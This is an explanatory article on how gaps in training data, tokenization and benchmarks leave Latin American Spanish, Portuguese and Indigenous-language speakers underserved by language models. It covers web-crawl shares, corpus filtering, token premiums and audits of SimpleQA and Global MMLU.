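# Latin America, Spanish and Portuguese in language technology: gaps in data and tests, their effects, and efforts to close them

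## The region's languages and how language technology depends on data

Language technology is software that works with human language: machine translation, speech recognition, search and, since the early 2020s, chatbots. Most of it now runs on language models, programs that learn to predict and produce text from large amounts of it. A model learns the words, habits and facts in its training text, and its developers judge it with tests. Both the text and the tests are mostly in English and mostly from a few rich countries. The great majority of Latin Americans speak Spanish or Portuguese, which have far more text online than most languages, but researchers in the region say the technology serves Latin Americans badly.

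### Who speaks what

CEPAL, the United Nations' economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean, estimates that the region had about 663 million inhabitants in 2024, or 8.1% of the world's population. Spanish is the region's largest language. *El español supera los 640 millones de usuarios potenciales* (Monreal, 2026) reports the latest estimate from the Instituto Cervantes, Spain's state language institute, of more than 520 million native speakers worldwide, 95 million people with limited competence and over 24 million learners. The latest breakdown by country is in the institute's *Spanish* (2025), which put the native total at 519 million.

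| Country | Native speakers of Spanish (millions) | Share of population | Limited competence (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 130.0 | 94% | 8.0 |
| Colombia | 52.1 | 98% | 1.0 |
| Spain | 47.3 | 96% | 1.7 |
| Argentina | 46.9 | 99% | 0.6 |
| Peru | 29.6 | 86% | 1.0 |
| Guatemala | 13.7 | 76% | 3.3 |
| Bolivia | 9.2 | 81% | 2.1 |
| Paraguay | 5.2 | 67% | 2.5 |

About one in eleven native Spanish speakers lives in Spain, and about one in four lives in Mexico. The Latin American countries and Puerto Rico together have about 411 million native speakers, or 79% of the world total.

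Portuguese is even more concentrated. The United Nations estimates that it has over 265 million speakers, and it is official in nine countries, according to Palma (2026) in *Portuguese sets its sights on global power status at the United Nations*. Brazil alone had 214.2 million inhabitants in July 2026, according to national statistics office figures reported in O Dia's *Crescimento populacional caiu para 0,37% em 2026, estima IBGE* (2026), so roughly four in five Portuguese speakers are Brazilian. Latin Americans make up most of the speakers of both Spanish and Portuguese.

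Native speakers of Spanish make up a little over 6% of the world's population of about 8.2 billion, and speakers of Portuguese a little over 3%. If the amount of training text in each language were proportional to its number of speakers, these would also be the two languages' shares of the world's training text. *The #Somos600M Project* (Grandury, 2024), the founding paper of a volunteer effort to build Spanish-language resources, gives a higher figure for Spanish, 7.5%, which includes learners.

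The Congressional Research Service's *Indigenous Peoples in Latin America* (2025) gives three counts of the region's Indigenous languages, all covering the same 20 countries: 551 from UNICEF in 2009, 558 from the World Bank in 2015, and 891 in 2025 from SIL International, which publishes a catalogue of the world's languages. SIL's count is higher because its catalogue lists many regional forms of Quechua and Zapotec separately, while other lists have one or a few entries for each. Quechua and Guaraní have more than five million speakers each, and Aymara, Nahuatl, K'iche' and Q'eqchi' more than one million each, while some other languages have few speakers left. The World Bank's *Languages at risk in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2019) classed 26% of the region's Indigenous languages as at risk of disappearing, and found that one in five Indigenous peoples had lost its language over the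 previous few decades.

These languages also account for the last column of the table. The Instituto Cervantes's "limited competence" group consists largely of Indigenous people whose schooling in Spanish stopped at primary level, along with foreign residents. In Guatemala and Paraguay, the group numbers in the millions. Even if a chatbot works well in Spanish, many of these people would be using it in their second language.

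### One language, several standards

Spanish and Portuguese are pluricentric languages, which means each has several national standards. A variety is the form of a language that one country, region or group uses. To tell a friend "you have", a Mexican says *tú tienes* and an Argentine says *vos tenés*, which differs in both pronoun and verb form. The Argentine form is standard in Buenos Aires, where newspapers and schoolteachers use it. To several friends, most people in Spain say *vosotros tenéis*, while Latin Americans say *ustedes tienen*, which most Spaniards use only on formal occasions. Portuguese also varies. In Brazil, a bus is an *ônibus* and "I am working" is *estou trabalhando*, while in Lisbon a bus is an *autocarro* and the usual phrase is *estou a trabalhar*.

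In *The Case of Spanish as a Pluricentric Language*, Grandury and Galvan-Sosa call the idea of a single "standard Spanish" a misconception that holds language technology back. They use the linguist Eugenio Coseriu's distinction between correct forms, which suit a situation, and exemplary forms, which belong to the standard. *Vos tenés* is exemplary in Argentina but not in Mexico. A model can therefore write grammatical Spanish that is wrong for its reader, such as a letter from an Argentine bank that addresses the customer as *tú*.

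How much regional differences matter depends on the task. Formal prose differs little between countries, so a reader in Lima has no trouble with a contract summary written in the Spanish of Madrid. Speech, advertising, jokes and the names of foods differ much more.

### How text becomes a product

A chatbot goes through several stages before anyone uses it, and a shortage of data at each stage produces its own kind of failure.

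To train a language model, developers start with a corpus, a collection of text gathered mostly from the web by programs. Filtering software then guesses the language of each page and removes duplicates, spam and text that looks poorly written. A page that mixes Spanish and Guaraní, as people in Paraguay often do, can confuse this software and be removed. Much of what people say never enters the corpus because they said it aloud or sent it in a private message. If no page explains how to register a small farm in Honduras, the model has nowhere to learn it. Many chatbots can now search the web while they answer, which helps with facts missing from the corpus if somebody has published them.

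The next step is to split the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the usual method, a program starts with single characters, joins the pair that most often occurs together into a new unit, and repeats this until it has a vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of units. Words that are frequent in the corpus end up whole and rare ones stay in pieces, so common English words are usually one token each. The Quechua word *wasiykunapi*, "in my houses", consists of *wasi* (house), *-y* (my), *-kuna* (plural) and *-pi* (in), but a vocabulary built from a corpus with little Quechua may split it at places that match none of these parts. Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token, so a language that needs more tokens for the same message costs more to use. It also leaves less room for other text, because a model can take in only a limited number of tokens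 at once.

Pretraining, the largest stage, comes next. The model reads the corpus and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could follow. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so as to reduce its average error:

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Because L is an average over tokens, it also equals a weighted sum, L = q₁L₁ + q₂L₂ + …, where each term covers one group of texts and q is that group's share of the tokens. A national variety that supplies 0.1% of the tokens has 0.1% of the weight in L, however many people speak it.

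A form that is rare in the training data can be even rarer in a model's output. Suppose that, when the context doesn't indicate a country, the corpus uses *tú* 95 per cent of the time and *vos* 5 per cent. The model's error is lowest when it predicts those same probabilities, but a product that always picks the most likely word will then write *tú* every time. Clues such as an Argentine place name or a user who writes *vos* can make *vos* more likely, if the corpus had enough examples for the model to learn the connection.

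A shortage of Spanish text does not necessarily cause an equal loss of quality in Spanish, because models transfer much of what they learn from one language to another. A Spanish answer about chemistry, for example, draws on English text about chemistry. This transfer helps little with facts that only local sources record, so some developers take a finished model and train it further on text from the region, which is called continued pretraining.

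A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to do so, using example requests and good answers. Open examples in Spanish were still scarce in 2024. Grandury found only about 14,000 that people had originally written in Spanish, against 227,000 in Catalan, which has roughly ten million speakers. Two publicly visible projects in Spain had produced the Catalan examples and 10,000 of the Spanish ones. How much data a language has therefore depends on whether some institution pays for the work, as well as on the number of speakers. The count excludes large companies' private collections and is now dated, but it shows why smaller teams turned to English examples and machine translation, which Grandury describes as error-prone. Even a perfect translation keeps the American setting, so the model learns, for example, to give advice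 in Spanish about US retirement accounts. Companies usually follow this stage with more training in which people or other models rate the answers, and the ratings reflect the raters' own standards for good Spanish.

Before release, developers score a model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and use the scores to choose between versions. A translated benchmark takes its questions from another language, usually English, while a native benchmark is written originally in the language and culture it tests. If every question about law concerns the United States, two versions that differ only in how well they know Colombian law get the same score, so the developer has no reason to prefer the better one or to fill the gap in the training text.

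*Structural Silence* (2026) describes a feedback cycle in which languages with a larger presence online supply more training data, which generally gives better models, and these, once released, attract users, research money and further development. English had a large advantage when the cycle began.

### Well resourced and underserved

In 2020 Pratik Joshi and colleagues sorted the world's languages into six classes by the data available for them. They counted labelled datasets, in which people have marked up text for a task, and unlabelled text, which they measured using Wikipedia. *Oral to Web* (2026) describes the scale as running from Class 5, the resource-rich "winners" such as English, to Class 0, the "left-behind" languages with virtually no digital presence. Spanish was in Class 5 and Portuguese in Class 4. Both languages also rank high on other measures. The Instituto Cervantes ranks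 Spanish second by share of web pages, though far behind English, and Palma cites United Nations data that rank Portuguese as the fifth most used language on the internet.

The classes date from before chatbots, when labelled datasets for single tasks were the scarce resource. A count of instruction examples in 2024 would have put Catalan above Spanish. *ABAQUS* (2026), a newer index of language resources, also objects that such classes hide the variation inside each class, and that "low-resource" means something quite different for Basque than for Arabic dialects. For Latin America, the classes also hide the variation within a single language. Spanish has one place on the scale, so a newspaper archive in Madrid raises the standing of Honduran Spanish even though it adds no Honduran text.

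The researchers' complaint and the high ranking are compatible once one asks what exactly is missing. Four gaps are involved.

Spanish and Portuguese, each taken as a whole, have less text per speaker, fewer instruction examples, and fewer tests than English. This language gap is moderate, and it is the only one of the four gaps that can show up in a ranking of major languages.

Within each language, some national varieties have less data than others. Grandury and Galvan-Sosa surveyed multicultural datasets and found that they significantly underrepresent the diversity of Spanish. More text from Spain would narrow the gap between Spanish and languages with more data, but it could widen the gap between national varieties of Spanish.

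Cultural content is also separate, because it concerns what the text is about. A model might handle *vos* perfectly but be unable to identify the Argentine office that issues tax numbers. Translating a million English pages into flawless Mexican Spanish would add almost no information about Mexico, even though it would add a lot of Spanish text.

Indigenous languages have the widest gap by far. Even ordinary text is scarce, and so are the tools that depend on it. Quechua and Nahuatl, unlike Spanish, are literally "low-resource" languages. Grandury links the shortage to the speakers' economic position and to the risk that some of the languages will die out.

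One person can face several of these gaps at once. For example, a farmer in Paraguay who speaks Guaraní at home and Spanish at the bank faces all four.

A shortage of data matters because it leads to an *equity gap*, in which people get worse or more expensive service, or are portrayed worse, because of where they live or how they speak. Identifying such a gap requires a comparison in which only the place or the speech changes. For quality of service, one can ask a chatbot the same question in Mexican and in Honduran Spanish and compare the answers. For price, one can count the tokens in the same message in English and in Quechua. If Quechua needs three times as many and the seller charges by the token, its speakers pay three times as much. For portrayal, one can ask for the same story about a Chilean and a Bolivian and see what changes besides the name.

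Scarce data and equity gaps do not always occur together. Knowledge carried over from English can make up for a shortage of Spanish text. A country can also appear in a lot of text and still be portrayed badly if most of its writers were outsiders repeating a stereotype, a generalized belief about a group applied to each of its members.

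## How much Spanish and Portuguese text models learn from, and where it comes from

Claims that language models are trained on too little Spanish or Portuguese are usually based on percentages, most of which come from the web samples regularly published by Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation. Its March 2025 sample held about 2.7 billion pages, according to its own statistics. Developers filter these samples and add books, computer code and other text. Large companies rarely publish the final mixture, so outsiders can't measure how much Spanish or Portuguese it contains and use the raw sample instead.

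### Shares of the web

Common Crawl identifies the language of each page with CLD2, a program that recognises 160 languages and can report up to three per page. *M-GATE*, a benchmark of grammar and translation in 30 languages (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), reports that 41.06% of pages were labelled English in March 2026, 4.66% Spanish and 2.53% Portuguese. German and Japanese each had more pages than Spanish, though each has less than a quarter as many speakers. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports that English's share had fallen slightly by July, to 40.58%.

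Other counts differ because they measure different things. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) counts each website once, regardless of size, and puts English at 49.5% of sites and Spanish at 6.0%. *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026), from OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, puts English at 20% of all web pages. The observatory argues in *MECILDI V1 First Run on Tranco Series* (2026) that earlier methods favoured English because they neglected sites with several language versions. For example, a program that checks only a hotel chain's front page may record English and miss the Spanish version.

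This objection applies more to counts of websites than to Common Crawl, which labels each page separately. Even if OBDILCI is right about the web as a whole, a model learns only from the pages that a crawler collected, so Common Crawl's lower figure for Spanish is more relevant to training text.

Spanish has a much smaller share of ready-made datasets. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Spanish-only datasets make up 0.2% of the data volume on Hugging Face, the main site where developers share datasets and models. This figure understates the Spanish available, because multilingual datasets, some of which include Spanish, make up another 35%.

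| Measure | English (%) | Spanish (%) | Portuguese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages in Common Crawl, March 2026 (Burkert and colleagues) | 41.1 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Pages on the whole web, estimate (OBDILCI) | 20.1 | 7.7 | 3.2 |
| Pages on the million most visited sites (OBDILCI) | 21.8 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Volume of single-language datasets on Hugging Face (*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*) | 57.4 | 0.2 | outside the top ten |

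According to TeleSemana (2026), the promoters of LatamGPT, a model that Chile's national AI centre is building with partners across the region, say that Spanish makes up about 4% of the data that large models train on and Portuguese about 2%. The article names no source for these figures, but they are so close to Common Crawl's that they probably describe the raw web. Rivero (2026) gives a lower figure in *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities*, writing that Spanish and Portuguese data represent "only 2-3%" of the training material of existing models. If that covers both languages together, it is less than half of their 7.2% share of Common Crawl. It could still be true of some models, since developers can give extra weight to English and code, but Rivero doesn't identify the models.

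### Text per speaker

The representation ratio compares a language's share of the data with its speakers' share of humanity:

R = (share of the data) ÷ (share of the world's population)

A ratio of 1 means that a language's share of the text equals its speakers' share of the world's people. With the promoters' 4% of the text and Grandury's 7.5% of the world's people, the ratio for Spanish is 4 ÷ 7.5 = 0.53. The March 2026 share raises it to 4.66 ÷ 7.5 = 0.62, and counting only native speakers raises it further, to about 0.73. Portuguese has 265 million speakers, or 3.23% of 8.2 billion people, so its ratio is 2.53 ÷ 3.23 = 0.78. English has about 1.5 billion speakers, including those who learned it later, or 18.3% of the world's people, so its ratio is 41.06 ÷ 18.3 = 2.2. English has 3.6 times as many pages per speaker as Spanish and 2.9 times as many as Portuguese.

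The same calculation for other languages, with the page shares and speaker totals that Burkert and colleagues list, puts these numbers in perspective.

| Language | Share of pages (%) | Speakers (millions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 0.038 | 0.37 | 8.4 |
| Polish | 2.04 | 40 | 4.2 |
| German | 5.98 | 135 | 3.6 |
| Chinese | 4.99 | 1,100 | 0.37 |
| Arabic | 0.65 | 370 | 0.14 |
| Guaraní | 0.001 | 6 | 0.01 |

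The amount of text per speaker measures fairness between groups of people, but a model's skill in a language depends more on the total amount of text. Icelandic has nearly four times as much text per speaker as English, but models are trained on very little Icelandic. Burkert and colleagues had models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, and had other models grade how much of the meaning survived. The scores closely followed the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl, with a correlation of 0.86.

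On a logarithmic scale of page share, Spanish is already near the top. Raising its ratio to 1 would mean multiplying its share by 1.6, which on that scale is about 4% of the distance from Fijian, at 0.0001% of pages, to English. If the pattern across languages held for changes within one language, the extra text would hardly improve translation into Spanish. It could help models far more with facts about the region, which the translation test doesn't measure, but only if the new text came from there.

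### Which country the text comes from

The language detector CLD2 labels both a Mexican recipe and a Madrid court ruling as Spanish, so researchers who want to know the country must infer it. The easiest clue to use is the ending of the web address. Common Crawl's March 2025 counts can be compared with the numbers of native Spanish speakers.

| Domain | Pages (millions) | Native Spanish speakers (millions) | Pages per 100 speakers |
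|---|---|---|---|
| Spain (.es) | 24.2 | 47.3 | 51 |
| Argentina (.ar) | 8.9 | 46.9 | 19 |
| Peru (.pe) | 2.2 | 29.6 | 7 |
| Mexico (.mx) | 8.3 | 130.0 | 6 |

By this measure, Spain has eight times as much text per speaker as Mexico. Portuguese has a similar imbalance. Brazil's .br domain has 43.6 million pages and Portugal's .pt has 8.4 million, so Brazil has about five times as many pages but some twenty times as many people.

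These counts are weak evidence. They include pages in every language, so Catalan and English pages on .es add to Spain's total. Colombia is missing from the table because companies worldwide use its domain, .co, as a general-purpose address. Above all, 43.5% of the crawl's pages are on .com, which Common Crawl can't assign to any region. If Mexican publishers choose .com more often than Spanish ones do, the table exaggerates Spain's lead.

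The crawler's coverage also varies from year to year. The share of pages from .br fell from 1.40% in 2021 to 0.49% in 2023, then returned to 1.41% in 2024, while the share from .es barely changed. Brazil's web is very unlikely to have shrunk by two thirds and recovered within a year, so the drop probably reflects changes in what was crawled. A corpus that relied on the 2023 crawls would have underrepresented .br pages.

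A better method is to look at the writing itself. De la Torre Veguillas, Gerdt and colleagues (2026) did this in *Teaching a Multilingual Translation Model Regional Varieties* for the Spanish part of MADLAD-400, a web corpus with 250.9 million Spanish documents from 5 million websites. Most of the team work for a company that translates and dubs for broadcasters in Spain, and they needed text in Spain's variety. They took pages on .es and on Latin American country domains as examples of each variety. They then deleted capitalised words, numbers and web addresses, so that a classifier could not rely on place names and brands, and trained it on the remaining text. The classifier scores each document from 0 (Latin America) to 1 (Spain).

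The team tested the classifier on unseen websites. Some 96% of the documents it scored at 0.9 or more came from domains in Spain, but it identified only 74% of the documents from those domains. Grammar supported the scores, with forms of *vosotros* appearing in 175 of every 1,000 documents scored at 0.9 or above but only 12 of every 1,000 scored below 0.1. On single sentences, the classifier performed close to chance because most sentences contain nothing regional.

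The team applied strict rules on top of the score and selected 71.1 million documents in Spain's Spanish (28% of the total) and 61.9 million in Latin American Spanish (25%). The other 47% met neither rule. In a hand-checked sample of 72 documents from the Spain group, none was Latin American, so the error rate is at most about 4%. The Latin American group is certainly too small, because the team excluded documents with *vos* forms to get a neutral variety, which removed much Argentine text.

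Based on a rough calculation from these proportions, the shortage of Spanish text appears to be in text from Latin America. The calculation assumes that MADLAD-400's mix also holds for the March 2026 crawl and that the documents in Spain's Spanish come from Spain. Spain would then have 1.3% of all pages and 0.6% of the world's people, a ratio of about 2.2, the same as for English. Latin America's native Spanish speakers make up 5% of the world's people. Even if they wrote every remaining Spanish page, they would have 3.4% of all pages, a ratio of about 0.7. If they wrote only the pages that met the strict rule, the ratio would be 0.23.

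Both assumptions could be wrong. Some of the "Spain" documents may be translations that foreign companies ordered in Spain's Spanish. The classifier may also have learned both topics and language, since words such as *euros* remain after names are deleted. But neither kind of document is Latin American, so the upper limit on Latin America's ratio is more reliable than the estimate for Spain.

A model can learn from a large amount of text from Spain and still not write like a Spaniard. The translation model trained on MADLAD-400 used *vosotros* in only 10% of the test sentences that called for it, and it mixed Latin American Spanish with Spain's. De la Torre Veguillas and colleagues give the example *Dejé mi teléfono celular en el coche* ("I left my cell phone in the car"), which has a Latin American word for the phone and what they class as Spain's word for the car. Many Mexicans also say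 *coche*, so dividing Spanish into two varieties accounts for little of the variation in how people use it.

There is no good measurement of how much Spanish web text comes from each Latin American country. The classifier groups them all together, and the domain counts leave out .com sites. Smaller countries probably have very little, since the team capped each country's domain at 15% of the Latin American sample to stop Mexico, Argentina and Chile from dominating.

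### What filtering removes

Regional text collected by a web crawl may still be lost before a model is trained on it. *Tucano 2 Cool* (Corrêa, Sen and colleagues, 2026) shows where this can happen by describing each step in building GigaVerbo-v2, an open Portuguese corpus of about 320 billion tokens. The team built the corpus at the University of Bonn to train the Tucano 2 models.

GigaVerbo-v2 combines Portuguese datasets that others had already cleaned and shared on Hugging Face with recent pages from Common Crawl. After filtering, the recent pages supplied only about 6 billion tokens, or 2% of the corpus. Most of the corpus therefore reflects earlier teams' filtering as well as GigaVerbo-v2's own.

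The team removed addresses on a blocklist and then checked each page's language with two programs. The first had to be at least 65% confident that the page was in Portuguese, and the second had to give it a score of at least 0.87. Mixed Portuguese and Spanish from the Uruguayan border could fail either test. The team then discarded pages with a lot of repetition, too little punctuation, unusual word lengths or too few common words such as *que* and *para*. They adjusted these rules to Portuguese to avoid losing text that rules for English would discard. Even so, a Brazilian forum where people write *q* for *que* and *vc* for *você* can fail the rule on common words, and a song with a long refrain can fail the rule on repetition.

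To remove near-copies, the team used a method called MinHash. It compares the five-word sequences in two documents and measures their similarity, s, as the number of sequences that the two share divided by the number of different sequences in both together. Instead of comparing whole documents, the program computes 112 short fingerprints for each, in 14 groups of eight. It treats two documents as copies if all eight fingerprints agree in at least one group. The probability of that is

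P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

Two documents with a similarity of 0.5 have a 5% chance of being treated as copies. The chance rises to 77% at a similarity of 0.75 and nearly 100% at 0.9. If two town halls in Bahia publish the same vaccination notice with different addresses and opening hours, the deduplication program will probably keep only one notice, and the other town's details will be lost. But deduplication can also help regional text by deleting the hundreds of copies of a news agency story that would otherwise outweigh local reporting.

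The last filters assess educational value and toxicity. The team used Qwen2.5-32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to rate 700,000 documents on a five-point scale for each. They then trained small classifiers on these ratings to score the whole corpus with less computation. The classifiers are imprecise. The better educational one scored 0.57 out of 1 at choosing among the five grades and 0.79 at separating educational from other text. Documents with a toxicity score above 3 went into a separate file, which holds 3 billion tokens, just under 1% of the total. The main corpus holds 318 billion tokens, of which 37% count as educational.

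GigaVerbo-v2 includes the other 63%, but its experiments give developers a reason to leave that text out. The team trained identical models on 46 billion tokens from different parts of the data and tested them on ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science. The model trained only on educational web pages got 32.8% right, while the one trained only on non-educational pages got 25.6%, about the same as guessing. Mixing educational pages with Portuguese text generated by Qwen models, which has no country of origin, gave the best result, 34.4%.

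The experiment shows that a small model learns more school science from educational text. It doesn't show that the other text is useless, because ARC Challenge doesn't test practical local knowledge, such as how to renew a fishing licence in Pará. The judge rated documents by their suitability for teaching from primary to secondary school, so a page about the licence would probably get a low grade. It is unknown how much regional text such filters remove. The labels on GigaVerbo-v2's documents cover educational value and toxicity, but not where the writer lived.

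### What a sentence costs in tokens

The text that survives filtering also shapes a model's vocabulary, the set of tokens into which it splits words, and the imbalance between languages in that text means Portuguese words are split into more tokens than English ones. Corrêa and colleagues tested eight vocabularies on 600,000 words of Portuguese. Alibaba's Qwen3 averaged 1.93 tokens per word and Meta's Llama 3.2 averaged 1.91, while the vocabulary the team built from Portuguese, English and code averaged 1.51. *The African Language Tax* (2026) puts the figure for English in current vocabularies between 1.22 and 1.26.

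Languages differ in how much they put into one word, so a fairer measure, often called the token premium, compares whole texts with the same meaning:

premium = (tokens in the translation) ÷ (tokens in the English original)

An invented example shows how it arises. "My cousins need their birth certificates." has six words and a full stop, and a vocabulary full of English words would make seven tokens of it. The Spanish version is *Mis primos necesitan sus partidas de nacimiento.* Suppose the vocabulary lacks two of these words and splits them:

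Mis | primos | neces | itan | sus | part | idas | de | nacimiento | .

That makes ten tokens, a premium of 10 ÷ 7 = 1.43. Two of the three extra tokens come from the vocabulary, and the third is the word *de*, which Spanish needs where English puts two nouns side by side. So even a perfectly fair vocabulary might leave some premium.

Two studies from 2023 made the problem widely known. Petrov and colleagues found that some languages need up to 15 times as many tokens as English for the same text, and that even some European languages close to English need about 1.5 times as many. Ahia and colleagues linked the extra tokens to higher prices and worse results for the languages that models split into the most pieces.

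The gap has since narrowed, though it remains wide for Quechua and Guaraní. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) compared versions of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Between OpenAI's 2023 and 2024 vocabularies, the premium fell from 1.47 to 1.23 for Spanish, from 1.47 to 1.15 for Brazilian Portuguese, from 1.76 to 1.59 for Quechua, and from 2.53 to 2.11 for Guaraní. Câmara founded a company that develops language models and has an interest in the argument, but the texts and vocabularies are public, so anyone can repeat the count. The premium also varies a little with the translation. Two Brazilian versions gave premiums of 1.15 and 1.22 with the same vocabulary.

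In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) counted tokens in English news and its professional translations, using vocabularies in use in 2026. The ratio of Spanish to English tokens was 1.23 for Google's Gemma 3, 1.26 for OpenAI's and Mistral's vocabularies, 1.43 for DeepSeek, 1.45 for Qwen3 and 1.46 for Llama 3. Anyone can download the models with the highest ratios, and downloadable models are the ones that a university or small company in the region is most likely to adapt.

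Spanish text takes more tokens than the same text in English, so at equal prices per token, text that costs $100 to process in English costs between $123 and $146 in Spanish. A model that can take in 128,000 tokens at once can therefore fit only as much Spanish text as would take 88,000 to 104,000 tokens in English.

Price thresholds can widen the cost difference between Spanish and English. According to Serval, Google charges $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro when a request has up to 200,000 tokens, and $4 per million when it has more. An English case file of 170,000 tokens costs $0.34. If Gemini splits text as Gemma 3 does, the same file in Spanish has about 209,000 tokens and costs $0.84, almost two and a half times as much. For short questions, the extra cost is a fraction of a cent.

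A premium compares languages within one vocabulary, so it can't be used to tell which company is cheapest. Anthropic's recent Claude models split all text into small pieces. They needed 84,000 tokens for the same English news that took 52,000 to 54,000 tokens with other vocabularies.

Developers can lower the premium by changing the mix of text they use to build the vocabulary. Serval trained test vocabularies on English and French, and raising the French share from zero to a quarter cut the French premium from about 1.8 to 1.17. Adding more French helped little and increased the number of tokens English needed. Because a vocabulary has limited space, languages outside the mix can also need more tokens. Serval's finished vocabulary, designed for French, English and code, needed 30% more tokens for Spanish than Mistral's did. In Câmara's comparison, however, the first Tucano model's vocabulary,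 built from Portuguese, needed about 24% fewer tokens for Guaraní than the best of the global vocabularies, perhaps because Guaraní spelling shares letter patterns with Portuguese.

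## Whom the tests of language models leave out

Developers use benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model, then adjust the data or the training and test again. Engineers call this hill-climbing, and people who build benchmarks plan for it. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), for example, leaves out questions that every leading model could already answer, so that developers have room to improve.

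A group of questions affects a model's score in proportion to its share of the test, just as a group of texts affects training in proportion to its share of the data. If five of a test's 4,000 questions are about one country, a model that goes from knowing none of the answers to knowing all five gains an eighth of a percentage point. A developer comparing two versions would hardly notice. If the test has no questions about a country, what a model knows about that country has no effect on its score.

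### One country's founding dates

OpenAI's SimpleQA, released in late 2024, has 4,326 short factual questions for models to answer without searching the web. Haas and colleagues write that it quickly became an industry standard. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built it. People whom the company calls AI trainers wrote the questions and linked each one to a page that supported the answer. A second trainer answered each question independently, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers agreed. To make sure the questions were hard, the writer was shown four answers from OpenAI's models and had to start again if all four were right.

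In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) audited the whole test and counted the questions about the Global South, a loose term for Latin America, Africa and much of Asia.

| Questions in SimpleQA | Number | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Colombia: when a municipality was founded | 117 | 2.7 |
| Colombia: everything else | 11 | 0.3 |
| Rest of the Global South | 234 | 5.4 |
| All other questions | 3,964 | 91.6 |

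If a model's score on the 234 questions in the third row rises from 30% to 50%, its total score rises by 1.1 points. An improvement of little more than one point on the rest of the test would raise the total by the same amount. The audit gives no separate total for Latin America, so it doesn't show how many of the 234 questions concern Mexico, Brazil or Honduras.

The rule that models must get a question wrong should have favoured questions about the Global South, because models tend to know less about it. There are still few such questions, which suggests that the shortage came from who wrote the questions and where they looked for them. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions.

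Colombia has more than a third of all the Global South questions, but that share overstates how well the test covers the country. Of the 128 Colombian questions, 117 are about founding dates, so the set covers at most a dozen kinds of fact. A model's score on them depends mostly on whether it has memorised those dates, and shows little about how well it can answer questions about Colombian courts, food or slang.

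Zahra and colleagues trace the 117 questions to one contributor. They are probably right, but this is an inference, because OpenAI didn't publish who wrote each question. Haas and colleagues, who counted 119 founding-date questions, say only that similar questions often seem to come from the same person, which they attribute to the writers' incentives. A writer who finds a list of towns and their founding dates can easily turn it into a hundred acceptable questions.

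For SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned version of SimpleQA with 1,000 questions, Haas and colleagues used software to find near-repeats. For example, they kept the question about the town of Tipacoque and dropped the ones about Motavita and Turbo. Knowing one list of dates now raises a model's score less, but deleting questions can't broaden the test's coverage of Colombia.

Google's newer test of remembered facts, part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), takes its questions from subjects that many users have shown interest in. This keeps one writer's choice of subjects from dominating the test, but it probably also favours countries with many users. Every answer must also be in Wikipedia, which excludes facts published only by a Peruvian ministry, for example.

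### How well the audit holds up

Zahra and colleagues also tried to measure how culturally narrow each question is. They scored every question from 0 to 2 on six dimensions, such as whether it depends on English-language sources and whether it leaves out the Global South or presents it through a colonial lens. The maximum total is 12, and a higher total means a narrower question. These scores are much weaker evidence than the counts.

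Automated rules first scored all the questions. Two people then independently scored a sample of 52 and discussed their disagreements. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. After the discussion, alpha was 0.94 for whether a question demands a single answer. It was −0.40, worse than chance, for the dimension on the Global South, which matters most for Latin America. Zahra and colleagues acknowledge that this dimension needs more work.

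The dimension on English-language sources has a different problem, because every SimpleQA question scored 1 on it. That point is more than half of SimpleQA's average total of 1.78. For comparison, the team wrote 50 questions meant to be culturally inclusive, which all scored 0 on this dimension and averaged 0.64 in total. Without this dimension, SimpleQA averages 0.78 and the team's questions still average 0.64, so nearly all of the difference between the two tests comes from a dimension that doesn't vary within either of them.

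The audit's abstract says that every SimpleQA question requires English-language sources, but in the team's own scheme a 1 means that sources in other languages exist. Seventy-two of the test's links lead to Spanish Wikipedia articles about Colombian municipalities. The team classified every link outside Wikipedia as English, so a Spanish-language page such as a Colombian town hall's own website would count as English.

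Some of the audit's other results can't be correct as printed. It gives average scores of 0.83 for questions about the Global North and 0.66 for questions with no location, but the lowest possible score is 1. It also describes the Colombian founding dates as Spanish colonial records, but two of the three dates that Haas and colleagues print, 1840 and 1968, are after Colombia's independence.

The counts are more reliable because the questions are public and Haas and colleagues arrived at almost the same number of founding dates. There is no second count of the 234 other questions, and their number depends on how the team decided what concerns the Global South, so the 5.4% is best read as approximate.

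### American questions in Spanish

SimpleQA is in English. Developers who want a score in Spanish or Portuguese often use a translated benchmark, most commonly a version of MMLU. MMLU is a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, compiled from English-language sources. Some subjects, such as US history, are deliberately about the United States.

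For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had 200 people review 2,850 MMLU questions, 50 from each subject, and mark those that required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. At least three people reviewed each question, and the majority decided. They marked 28% of the questions. Of those that required regional knowledge, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe, which together give the 84.9% that Zahra and colleagues and others quote. Reviewers could choose North or South America but not Central America, so they could have counted a question about Mexico as North American. There can't have been many such questions, because 73.9% of the questions tagged as Western culture were about the United States.

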